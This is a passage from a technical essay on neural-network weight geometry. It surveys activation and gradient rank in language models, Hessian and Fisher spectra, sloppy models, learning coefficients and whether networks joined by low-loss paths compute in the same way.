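*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports similar differences in small transformers that had grokked, meaning that they began to generalize long after fitting their training data. The embedding matrix, which contains the vectors for the input tokens, could have up to 97 dimensions. About 9 directions accounted for 95% of its sum of squares and about 30 for 99%, but 8 were enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy. Most of the roughly 21 directions that raised the share from 95% to 99% therefore had little influence on whether the answers were right.

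### Activation rank in language models

Language models seem to leave much less freedom in their activations than the example with k = 100. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied three kinds of activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B: the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the MLP (the fully connected part of each transformer layer), and the residual stream, the running total to which both add their outputs. They collected 10 million vectors of each kind, each with 4,096 numbers. To measure how many directions matter for prediction, they deleted the activations and then restored them one direction at a time, strongest first.

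| Share of the 4,096 dimensions | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, using the singular values | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Directions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 and on other text datasets. The low rank of the attention outputs frees few weights in later layers, because the network adds these outputs to the residual stream before another weight matrix multiplies them. Those matrices receive a rescaled copy of the residual stream, which fills nearly all its dimensions. If we take an effective rank of 90% to mean k = 0.9d, about 10% of the weight directions in such a matrix are free, compared with 80% in the example.

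The activations can look simpler when measured by stable rank, because a few very strong directions can make it low even if thousands of weaker ones matter for the output. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that the stable rank of the query, key and value activations is low in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

### Gradient rank in language models

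The rank of the gradients is harder to measure, because a language model has a separate gradient for each of its tens of thousands of possible next tokens. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimated this rank for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The rank is the r in the count for a weight matrix that writes into the residual stream, because the matrix's outputs enter the stream unchanged.

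The researchers estimated r using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into a large number of features, rather than computing the gradients' singular values directly. They counted the features whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold. The count dipped at one intermediate autoencoder size and then recovered, but overall it grew only 4.35-fold while the autoencoders became 64 times larger. A curve fitted to the four counts after the dip levelled off at about 1,990, or 86% of the 2,304 available dimensions. This estimate rests on only 200 prompts, and the upper end of its 95% interval, 545 to 5,130, is well above the number of dimensions. The participation ratio of the features' effects was only about 280. So r could be close to the full width or far below it, depending on the measure and on where the curve really levels off.

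Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found a much smaller number in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that shows how a small change to the residual stream before the layer changes the stream after it, and multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product over all layers had an effective rank of 6.7 out of 4,096, calculated from squared singular values. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the effective rank from about 326 to 42.

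The product describes a single linear map through the network, while r counts the directions that matter for at least one example in the dataset, so r need not be 7 or 42. If each of 512 examples is sensitive to only one direction and these directions are all independent, every map has rank 1 but r is 512.

More examples can therefore raise the gradient rank even if each example is sensitive to few directions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) measured the gradients of the training loss at the outputs of Pythia language models, before the gradients pass back through the last weight matrix. Their rank grew rapidly with the number of examples and approached the size of the vocabulary. Reconstructing 99.9% of the gradient took up to 30,000 directions, though relatively few captured 50–70% of it. In the layers below, the rank cannot exceed the width of the residual stream.

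### Combining the two

A single ranking can combine both kinds of variation, without a separate cutoff for each. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, ranked weight directions this way in the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, using about 20 million tokens of training text. They averaged hhᵀ over the activations h and ggᵀ over the loss gradients g, giving two matrices with eigenvalues μⱼ and λᵢ. The loss curvature along the weight direction that links a pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, is roughly λᵢμⱼ. A direction is therefore flat if its activations barely vary, if the output barely responds, or if both effects are moderately small.

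The formula treats activations and gradients as if they varied independently. In the example with two inputs and two units, it assigns a curvature of ¼ to all four weights, although two of them have no effect to leading order.

The model used even its flattest directions. Merullo and colleagues compared passages that the model could recite from its training data with ordinary text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flatter half of the directions was 23.1% more active on the memorized passages, while the steepest tenth was 26% more active on ordinary text. Removing the flattest components from the weights greatly reduced recitation and made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but left logical reasoning largely intact. Each memorized passage depends strongly on its own few directions, but these matter for so little of the data that their average curvature is low, and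 a cutoff based on that average would count them as free.

### Data that leave the old subspace

Suppose a new example has an activation vector h + e, where h lies in the old k-dimensional subspace and e is perpendicular to it. A change Δ that was free on the old data alters the layer's totals by Δe. Keeping the outputs exactly the same therefore also requires Δe = 0, which adds one condition on each of the m rows. In the layer with 512 units, each new independent activation direction removes 512 free directions from the weights. The number of free directions falls from 210,944 to 210,432 after one such example and to zero after 412.

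New data can also add directions to the gradients, so that weight changes that had no effect to leading order now have one. New inputs can also separate ReLU units that used to switch on together. In the seven-weight network, a training input of 1 turns on one hidden unit but not the other, and the two functions that agreed on all the earlier data give different outputs for this input.

Before the new data arrive, training has little reason to choose any particular values in the free directions. The gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights is a sum of terms ghᵀ, and every row of such a term is a multiple of h. Plain gradient descent therefore moves the weights only within the span of the activations. In the input layer, whose inputs stay the same throughout training, the part of each weight vector outside this span keeps its random starting value. Two runs can thus respond differently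 to an input that leaves the subspace, even if they agree on all the training data. (In deeper layers, the span shifts during training, and optimizers such as Adam adjust each weight's step separately, so the argument is only approximate there.)

Weight decay shrinks the weights, and in the free directions no gradient from the data opposes the shrinking. The data still don't determine the weights in these directions, but separate runs should end at similar values, close to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network trained with weight decay will tend to ignore kinds of variation absent from the training data.

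Methods for continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, use the free directions to avoid forgetting. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced a method that, after each task, stores directions spanning most of the activations in each layer. When the network learns the next task, the method subtracts the part of each weight update that lies in the stored directions. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) describes the stored set as covering only the dominant activations, so a cutoff again determines how much the old outputs may change. The stored subspace grows with each task, leaving fewer free directions, and the width of the layer limits how long this can continue.

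The remaining directions may also be of little use for the next task. *BISECT* (2026) argues that natural images from different tasks vary mostly in the same directions, so a new task's activations are very weak in the directions that the old tasks left free. The paper proves that the gradient in those directions is at most a multiple of the activations' size there. This explains why methods that confine updates to the old free directions lose accuracy on collections such as ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Adding more images of a familiar kind may therefore leave most of these directions nearly free, even if hardly any remain exactly free.

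## Counting the weight combinations that data fix

Counting free directions one layer at a time misses how weights in different layers can compensate for one another, as a and b do in f = a·b·x. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured how strongly the layers interact in a language model with 0.6 billion weights. They multiplied the Hessian by a random direction v and took the part of the result for one transformer layer. Then they set v to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. On average, the two results for the layer differed by 94% of the size of the first. Each of the 28 layers interacts with 27 others, so even weak coupling between pairs of layers can add up to this much. A count for the whole network therefore has to start from a matrix that covers all the weights.

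### Eigenvalues of the full matrix

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, a move of length t raises the loss by about ½ht², so a tolerance ε allows moves of up to √(2ε/h). Suppose we call a combination of weights fixed if it cannot move as far as some chosen distance r. The fixed combinations are then those with

h > 2ε/r²

and the number of such eigenvalues is the count.

The Hessian of the training loss is not ideal for this purpose. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and some of the eigenvalues are then negative. Many researchers use the Fisher information matrix instead, which is the average over the inputs x of

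Σ_c p_c(x) ∇log p_c(x) ∇log p_c(x)ᵀ

Here p_c(x) is the network's probability for answer c, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues and does not depend on the correct answers. If the behavioural loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the difference in outputs, the matrix is the Hessian of that loss at the trained network. For the usual loss of classifiers and language models, it also equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the loss's curvature when the network's raw outputs are treated as linear functions of the weights.

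The first measurements, on small networks, showed a few isolated eigenvalues and a large cluster near zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reported that enlarging the network added eigenvalues only at and around zero. Sagun, Evci and colleagues found in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) that changing the data, for example by making the categories harder to separate, affected only the isolated eigenvalues. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern in full-size image classifiers and noted that there were arguably as many isolated eigenvalues as categories. By that count, the data would fix only about ten combinations of weights in a network that sorts images into ten categories.

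The cluster near zero has more structure than this count shows. In *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025), Bauer, Bialek and colleagues studied a 20-layer ResNet with about 270,000 weights that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. For each of 1,500 images, they computed the gradient of each of the ten log-probabilities with respect to the weights, giving 15,000 vectors. The 15,000 × 15,000 matrix of dot products between these vectors has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix estimated from them, and is far easier to handle. They found a long tail of eigenvalues below the ten or so large ones, spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious lower end.

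The tail developed during training, as moderate eigenvalues became smaller. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, the network still learned to classify every training image, but it had more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the smallest. The count therefore depends on the task, even if the images and the architecture stay the same. Their method can find at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so it provides little information about most of the 270,000 directions, although the shape of the spectrum settled quickly as they added images.

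In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked much further into the tail of a language model's Hessian spectrum. The model has 168 million weights, so its Hessian has about 3 × 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. But multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. The Lanczos method starts from a random vector, makes a series of these multiplications, and condenses the results into a small matrix. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of the Hessian, and an accompanying number estimates the group's size. As a rule of thumb, m multiplications resolve eigenvalues down to 1/m² of the largest. Meterez and colleagues made 1,200, enough to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. The intermediate vectors for one version of the model filled about 750 gigabytes.

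In the models trained with small and medium batches, the Gauss–Newton matrix had about as many large eigenvalues as the vocabulary had tokens (8,192). These belonged mostly to the last weight matrix, which produces the scores for the next token. In the tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to 1/i, with a fitted exponent of 0.96. The directions in the tail involved every type of layer, roughly in proportion to its number of weights.

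With a 1/i tail, reducing the tolerance ε by a factor of ten increases the number of combinations that count as fixed about tenfold. If 100,000 combinations count as fixed at one tolerance, about ten million do at a tolerance a hundred times smaller, equal to 6% of the number of weights. The spectrum has no gap in this range that would provide a natural cutoff.

Measurements on larger models are much coarser. Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights, using only ten multiplications. By the same rule of thumb, ten multiplications resolve eigenvalues down to a hundredth of the largest, which excludes nearly all of the range of the smaller model's tail. They also found very large negative eigenvalues, and describe the result as only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model.

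### Rescaling the weights

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh and colleagues challenged the claim that flat minima generalize better. They pointed out that rescaling a ReLU unit changes the curvature of the loss but not the function, so one can make the same network look as sharp as one likes. This objection applies equally to counting the weight combinations that data fix.

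A network with four weights computes f = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and is trained to match x₁ + x₂, where the inputs vary independently around zero and each has an average square of 1. The loss is (a₁b₁ − 1)² + (a₂b₂ − 1)². If all four weights are 1, the Hessian has the eigenvalues 4, 4, 0 and 0. Changing (a₂, b₂) to (10, 0.1) leaves the function the same but raises one of the 4s to about 200. If we count a weight combination as fixed when its eigenvalue is above a tenth of the largest, the first setting has two fixed combinations and the second has one.

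*Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) uses such a relative cutoff because multiplying the whole loss by a constant multiplies every eigenvalue, so an absolute cutoff would classify the same landscape differently. But a relative cutoff does not help when the weights are rescaled. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues describe the same problem in scientific models in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), where changing the unit of a rate from hertz to kilohertz alters the eigenvalues. They point out that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any positive definite matrix without changing any prediction.

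One reply to the objection is that rescaling doesn't change the number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero at a minimum. The example has two both before and after. But real data rarely make an eigenvalue exactly zero, so this number mostly reflects the architecture's exact symmetries.

Another option is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. If a grows by a small fraction s and b by a small fraction u, their product grows by a fraction of about s + u, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). The eigenvalues for proportional changes are therefore the same at both settings. This works for the rescaling of ReLU units but not for the symmetry inside attention heads, which mixes weights with one another. It also fails for a weight of zero, which no proportional change can move.

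Trained networks may also use little of this freedom if gradient descent balances the sizes of the weights, as Entezari and colleagues argue. When Meterez and colleagues divided out the scale that the optimizer Adam assigns to each weight, the tail of the Gauss–Newton spectrum kept its exponent and shifted only by a constant factor. That shift is still enough to change how many eigenvalues lie above a given cutoff.

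### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Researchers who fit models in physics and biology had met spectra of this kind before. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of several substances that decay at unknown rates θ₁, θ₂ and so on, when the measurements show only the total:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t) + …

Slightly raising the other rates can make up for a small decrease in one. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix then decrease by a roughly constant factor from one to the next. Parameter combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. A model with many sloppy combinations is called a sloppy model. Seventeen models from systems biology all had this pattern of eigenvalues.

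Bauer and colleagues found a wide range of eigenvalues in a model of three types of neuron that generate a feeding rhythm in crabs. The model has twenty parameters, which set the numbers of different ion channels, and its largest eigenvalue is about 10¹⁰ times its smallest. Some combinations of parameters can therefore vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm.

In a small sloppy model, the number of fixed combinations grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks. If each eigenvalue is a third of the one before, making the tolerance ten times smaller adds only about two combinations. The eigenvalues of Bauer and colleagues' ResNet are also spaced almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, but there are far more of them, so each tenfold reduction adds roughly the same large number. With the language model's 1/i tail, each tenfold reduction adds about ten times as many combinations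 as the last. Both networks have a few stiff directions and a long tail, but the ResNet more closely resembles a classical sloppy model.

Sloppy combinations rarely correspond to separate parts of a system. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a genetic network in fruit-fly embryos. Its parameters are sloppy, but one cannot delete a gene and keep the same performance, even after readjusting everything else. Similarly, a neural network can have many nearly free directions even if removing any unit would change the network's performance.

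### The manifold of predictions

Because eigenvalues depend on how one writes the parameters, Transtrum and colleagues also study the predictions themselves. For m measurements, each parameter setting gives m predictions, which together define a point in m-dimensional space. The set of all these points is the model manifold. Rescaling the weights of f = a·b·x while keeping ab = 1 leaves the point unchanged.

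In sloppy models, the manifold usually has edges, because parameters can go to extremes while the predictions stay finite. When a decay rate goes to infinity, for instance, its term disappears from the sum, so the edges also offer a way to build simpler models. The widths of the manifold fall by a roughly constant factor from one dimension to the next, which makes it a "hyper-ribbon", long in one direction, much narrower in the next, and extremely thin in most others. The widths fall this way because the predictions vary smoothly, and once a few points on a smooth curve are known, the points between them can vary only a little.

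This explanation does not carry over directly to neural networks. A large network can fit even randomly labelled images, so its full model manifold is not thin, but training might visit only a thin part of it. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 2,296 combinations of architecture, size, optimizer, other training settings and random start. The networks had from 0.3 million to 44 million weights. The researchers saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

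They represented each model by its probabilities for all 50,000 training images. With ten categories, each image has nine independent probabilities, so the space of predictions has 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two models with probabilities p and q was

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

where n runs over the N images and c over the categories. Mao and colleagues then looked for a few coordinates that reproduce the distances between all pairs of models. By their measure, called explained stress, three coordinates captured 76% of the structure and fifty captured 98%. In a smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, the figures were 84% and 96%.

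Architecture had the most influence on a network's path through this region, while its size mainly affected how quickly it progressed. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same paths when trained on correct labels. Some models strayed far from the common region, but many returned with further training.

Many weight settings give the same predictions, and the manifold cannot show how many, so fifty dimensions of predictions do not imply fifty fixed combinations of weights. Explained stress also depends on the squares of the eigenvalues of the distance matrix, so large differences, such as those between trained and untrained models, dominate it. An explained stress of 98% means that the remaining coordinates hold only 0.04% of the sum of squares, but the differences between two well-trained networks could lie largely in those coordinates.

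The results also depend on which images are used. For the test images, three coordinates captured 63% and fifty captured 95%, and the architectures differed more clearly. Among models with a training error below 10%, the paths ended within 0.02 of the correct labels on the training images, but up to 0.58 away on the test images.

### Why the data might keep the manifold thin

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, attribute the thin manifold to the data rather than to a limit on what the network can express. The eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix, which measure how strongly the inputs vary in each direction, fall off quickly for images, text and sound. They study the effect of this fall-off in linear regression trained by gradient descent.

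Let the i-th eigenvalue be kᵢ = e^(−c(i−1)), so that a larger c means a faster fall. With step size α, each training step multiplies the error along the i-th direction by 1 − αkᵢ. After T steps, the error has mostly gone in directions where αkᵢT is much larger than 1 and has hardly changed where it is much smaller. The boundary lies near

i = ln(2αT)/c

With c = 0.5, α = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, this gives about 14 directions. Training ten times as long adds only about five.

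In the strong directions, all runs move towards the same targets. Runs with different starting weights stay different in the remaining directions, but the inputs barely vary there, so these differences have little effect on the predictions. The predictions therefore tend to stay within a few dimensions if the data's eigenvalues fall quickly and the starting weights are small compared with those of the solution. Larger starting weights and longer training generally increase the number of dimensions, though eigenvalue decay, starting weight size and training time interact in more complicated ways.

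Mao and colleagues extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent and to kernel machines, which learn a linear combination of fixed functions. They do not derive it for deep networks, whose internal features change during training. Their evidence for a connection to deep networks is the empirical finding that coordinates computed from linear models alone also captured much of the structure among deep networks, though less well than those computed from the networks themselves.

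### Volume instead of curvature

Because curvature at a single point can mislead, singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, uses volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings, within a chosen region around a minimum, whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. The learning coefficient is

λ = lim ε·(d/dε) log V(ε), as ε goes to 0

The exponent λ is the power of ε with which the volume of weights whose loss is at most ε shrinks. If the loss depends on one weight as w², these weights form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. If k weights matter in this way, the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. Weights that have no effect multiply the volume by a constant and leave λ unchanged, so the number of weights that matter is 2λ.

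For losses that are not quadratic, this count can differ from the number of nonzero eigenvalues. If the target for f = a·b·x is zero for every input, the loss is a²b², which is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0. These settings form a cross, and at its centre every entry of the Hessian is zero, so it has no nonzero eigenvalues. The learning coefficient there is ½, which gives a count of 1, because only one weight is free along each arm of the cross.

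Bushnaq and colleagues adapt this idea to trained networks in two ways. They replace the training loss with the behavioural loss, and they keep ε at a finite value because they want to ignore small differences in outputs:

λ(ε) = ε·(d/dε) log V(ε)

The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is then 2λ(ε). Their example is a loss with a single weight,

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

where c is small. To find the volume, we solve L(w) = ε for w², which gives w² = ½(√(c⁴ + 4ε) − c²). The volume V(ε) is twice the square root of this, and differentiating its logarithm gives

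λ(ε) = ¼(1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

Well below ε = c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2√ε/c and λ is close to ½. Well above c⁴, the fourth-power term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4) and λ is close to ¼. For c = 0.1, the crossover is around ε = 0.0001:

| Tolerance ε | Width of the low-loss interval | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
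| 10⁻⁴ | 0.157 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻² | 0.617 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.995 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The count also depends on the region over which one measures the volume. In the noisy two-pixel example, the behavioural loss is 0.0001t² in one direction and about 4t² in the other. If the weights can move without limit, the low-loss region is an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so the effective parameter count is 2 at every tolerance, however flat one direction is. If t cannot exceed 1 in either direction, the flat direction stops contributing to the count once ε is well above 0.0001, and the count falls to about 1. So a finite tolerance removes a quadratic direction from the count only if the weights have a limited range, just as the eigenvalue count requires a distance r.

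In the limit of small ε, rescaling the weights does not change the learning coefficient. Any smooth and reversible change of the weights multiplies small volumes by a finite factor, which does not affect the power of ε at which the volume shrinks. At a finite tolerance, rescaling can change which directions reach the edge of the region, and so can change the count.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

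No one can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights, but sampling can be used to estimate the learning coefficient. Suppose we draw weight settings with probability proportional to e^(−L/τ), where τ acts like a temperature. Bauer and colleagues use the standard physics result that, near a quadratic minimum with K parameters, the average loss is Kτ/2 above the minimum, whatever the eigenvalues are. Dividing this rise by τ gives the learning coefficient, K/2. Practical estimators use the same relation, measuring the average rise in loss during a random walk around the trained weights.

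The flattest directions make such estimates difficult. The steepest direction limits the step size, because larger steps would make the walk unstable. The walk then needs on the order of a million steps to spread out fully along a direction whose eigenvalue is a million times smaller. Until then, that direction contributes less than its share of ½ to the estimate. The language model that Meterez and colleagues studied has eigenvalues spanning at least this range, so a walk of a few thousand steps would underestimate its learning coefficient. A longer walk includes more of the flat directions, but it may leave the neighbourhood of the trained network.

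Testing an estimator on a model with a known learning coefficient can reveal errors in the method, but it cannot show that a walk in a language model was long enough. A more direct check is to extend the walk and see whether the estimate keeps rising. This check should be repeated at several temperatures and for regions of different sizes.

### Choosing the data and the tolerance

A natural tolerance ε for judging what n independent examples could determine is about 1/n. Bayesian inference multiplies the probability of each weight setting by e^(−nL(θ)), so settings whose loss is many times 1/n above the minimum become very improbable. As n grows, only settings with loss ever closer to the minimum remain plausible, which is why singular learning theory takes ε to zero. *Learning Capacity* (2023) writes p(N, ε) for the number of weight combinations that N data points strongly constrain, which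 depends on both N and ε. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, ten times as many examples would fix roughly ten times as many combinations.

This tolerance is too strict for deciding whether two networks do the same thing. Meterez and colleagues trained their model on 3 billion tokens. If each token counted as an independent example, 1/n would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below any difference in loss that would normally matter. Training also does not fix everything that the data could determine. In the linear model, directions with eigenvalues well below 1/(αT) stay near their random starting values, even if the data could fix them.

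Bushnaq and colleagues' suggestion to base the tolerance on the variation between training runs is better suited to explaining a network. They point out that a transformer trained on modular addition can contain parts whose removal improves the loss, and these parts should not count as part of its algorithm. However, a tolerance large enough to exclude them may also exclude rare abilities, such as reciting the memorized passages that Merullo and colleagues studied. A researcher who wants to explain recitation needs a smaller tolerance or a dataset in which those passages are common.

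The dataset should contain the kinds of input for which the explanation has to hold. Once there is enough data, adding more of the same kind makes little difference. Meterez and colleagues found no significant change in the spectrum when they computed it from 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. According to Transtrum and colleagues, a model with many undetermined parameters can still predict well for new kinds of input if the new predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the old data.

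A single count is most informative if it holds over a wide range of tolerances. In the two-pixel example, with moves limited to 1, the count is close to 1 for tolerances well above 0.0001 and well below 4. In the tail of the language model's spectrum, the count doesn't level off in this way, so a curve of the count against the tolerance ε describes the tail better than any single effective parameter count.

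## Whether connected networks compute in the same way

Every network on a low-loss path fits the data about equally well, but these networks may still differ in their predictions on ordinary inputs, their responses to unusual ones, or the internal steps they use. Two networks can agree in one of these respects and differ in another.

### A network with two routes

Suppose one part of a network computes a function A(x), another part computes B(x), and the output is a mixture of the two:

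f(x) = a·A(x) + (1 − a)·B(x)

If A and B agree on all the data, the output on the data does not depend on a. Changing a from 1 to 0 therefore moves the network along a straight path of constant loss, from using only A to using only B. If A and B agree only approximately, the squared error along this path never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

The two-pixel function from earlier is a small case, with A(x) = x₁ and B(x) = x₂. On the data the two pixels are equal, but for the input (1, 0) A is 1, B is 0 and the output is a. Call an input on which the routes disagree a conflict input. Anyone who knows A and B can work out the mixture from a single one:

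a = (f(x) − B(x)) / (A(x) − B(x))

In an image classifier, A might respond to an object's shape and B to its background. A picture of the object in front of the wrong background is then a conflict input.

Suppose instead that both routes multiply two numbers x and y, using hidden units that square their input. Route A uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and route B uses xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. For 7 and 5, A computes (144 − 4)/4 and B computes (144 − 49 − 25)/2, and both give 35. The routes agree on every pair of numbers, so there are no conflict inputs, and changing a never changes the output. No dataset can determine a, so the freedom to change it no longer comes from the data.

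The two routes still take different steps, and changing a unit inside the network can reveal the mixture. Setting route A's unit for (x − y)² to zero raises the output by a(x − y)²/4, which equals a when x and y are 7 and 5.

### How much predictions differ along a path

Averaging the predictions of two networks is one way to test whether they differ, because averaging two identical networks gains nothing. For squared error,

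((f₁ + f₂)/2 − y)² = ½(f₁ − y)² + ½(f₂ − y)² − ¼(f₁ − f₂)²

Over a dataset, the loss of the averaged prediction is therefore lower than the two networks' average loss by a quarter of their behavioural loss relative to each other. This identity does not hold for classification error, but averaging can reduce that error only if the networks' predictions differ.

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues applied this test to a curve between two ResNet-164 networks trained on CIFAR-100. They averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of the network at position t on the curve. The test error began to fall at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onwards it was as low as when they averaged the predictions of the two separately trained networks at the ends. So less than halfway along the curve, the predictions already differed enough from those at the start to give the full benefit of averaging.

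Benton and colleagues showed such differences using a dataset of points on two interleaved spirals in a plane. They found a low-loss tetrahedron in the weight space of an eight-layer classifier and sampled networks from inside it. All of the networks fitted the training points almost perfectly, but their boundaries between the spirals were in different places.

The networks near a single mode may still be less varied than separately trained ones. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared the two on CIFAR-10, using four methods to sample networks around one trained network. Separately trained networks offered a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage grew with harder problems and more powerful networks. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) argues that this limit is avoidable, and that networks joined by straight low-loss lines can still make diverse predictions.

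Networks that perform equally well can depend on their inputs in different ways. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) compared the gradients of the output with respect to the input, which many explanation methods use to estimate which parts of an input matter. Equally accurate networks often had very different gradients at the same test point. Averaging several networks drawn from low-loss curves brought the gradients closer together. But these gradients describe only the effect of small changes to an ordinary input, and a network's response to a conflict input can depend on much larger changes.

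### Mechanism as a set of invariances

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built a definition of mechanism on large, deliberate changes to the input. They assume that independent hidden variables generate each example, such as an object's shape and its background. An intervention gives one of these variables a new value and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to changes in variable i if its average loss stays the same:

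L(D) = average over α of L(D with variable i set to α)

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions.

Lubana and colleagues argue that one can test the variables one at a time, because a network that is invariant to each of two interventions must be invariant to both together. Their proof assumes that the invariance also holds for inputs that another intervention has already altered. This assumption can fail when several attributes agree throughout the data. Suppose a network chooses between two categories by a majority vote of three such attributes. Randomizing any one of them doesn't change the network's choice, because the other two still form a majority, but randomizing two causes errors on a quarter of the examples.

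The definition also counts the two multiplication routes as the same mechanism, because they respond identically to every change in x and y. It describes how networks respond to unusual inputs, but networks with the same invariances may still use different internal steps.

To create networks with different invariances, Lubana and colleagues added an easy cue to three image datasets:

- In CIFAR-10, they placed a 3 × 3 box at a position that depended on the category.
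- In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box depended on the first digit of the category's number and its position on the second.
- In a dataset called Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from the matching category of another dataset.

Researchers could remove a visual cue in the images, randomize it, or keep it and replace the rest of the image. Networks tend to learn the simplest attribute that predicts the label. When the cue and the label were highly correlated in training, the networks relied on the cue alone. Networks trained without the cue ignored it when it appeared.

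### Curved paths join different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with and without cues, and looked for paths between the two kinds of network. A network that ignores the cue is still accurate on images that contain it, so both networks can have low loss on the same data. Quadratic curves, trained by the method of Garipov and colleagues, connected them easily. The loss rose along straight lines, even after the researchers reordered the units of one network to match the other.

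Networks at different points on a curve responded differently when the researchers randomized the cue or the image, so a single low-loss path contained networks with different mechanisms. A curve trained on one version of the data also did not keep the loss low on the altered versions.

From these results, they conjectured that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after their units are matched to account for the architecture's symmetries.

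They tested the conjecture by training networks on images with cues and then fine-tuning them, or training them further, for 100 passes through images without cues. With small or medium step sizes, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the cue. With large steps, a barrier appeared between the two and the fine-tuned network became invariant to the cue. A barrier also appeared, even with small steps, when the cue had predicted the label perfectly, because networks trained on such cues had learned nothing about the images themselves and had to acquire a new mechanism to fit the images without cues.

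Lubana and colleagues also prove a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose outgoing weights are all fixed at the same positive value. Suppose two such networks fit the data exactly, and so does every network on the straight line between them. On any example, each unit's output is a convex function of the position on the line, and these outputs add up to a constant. Convex functions can add up to a constant only if each is linear, so no unit can switch on or off along the line. Corresponding units in the two networks must therefore be on for the same examples.

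An attribute's complexity here means the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the categories. According to the theorem, networks that use attributes of different complexity need units that switch on for different examples, so no reordering of the units connects them by a straight zero-loss line. The theorem excludes a straight line between certain networks with different mechanisms, which is the converse of the conjecture that such a line exists between networks with the same mechanism.

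The theorem also depends on the outgoing weights being fixed. In the two-route network, a and 1 − a are outgoing weights, and changing them gives a straight, flat path between different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, noting that one can interpolate between any two solutions of a system of linear equations. They consider these exceptions mainly theoretical because networks tend to learn all attributes of the same complexity at once, which leaves no second mechanism of that complexity to learn separately.

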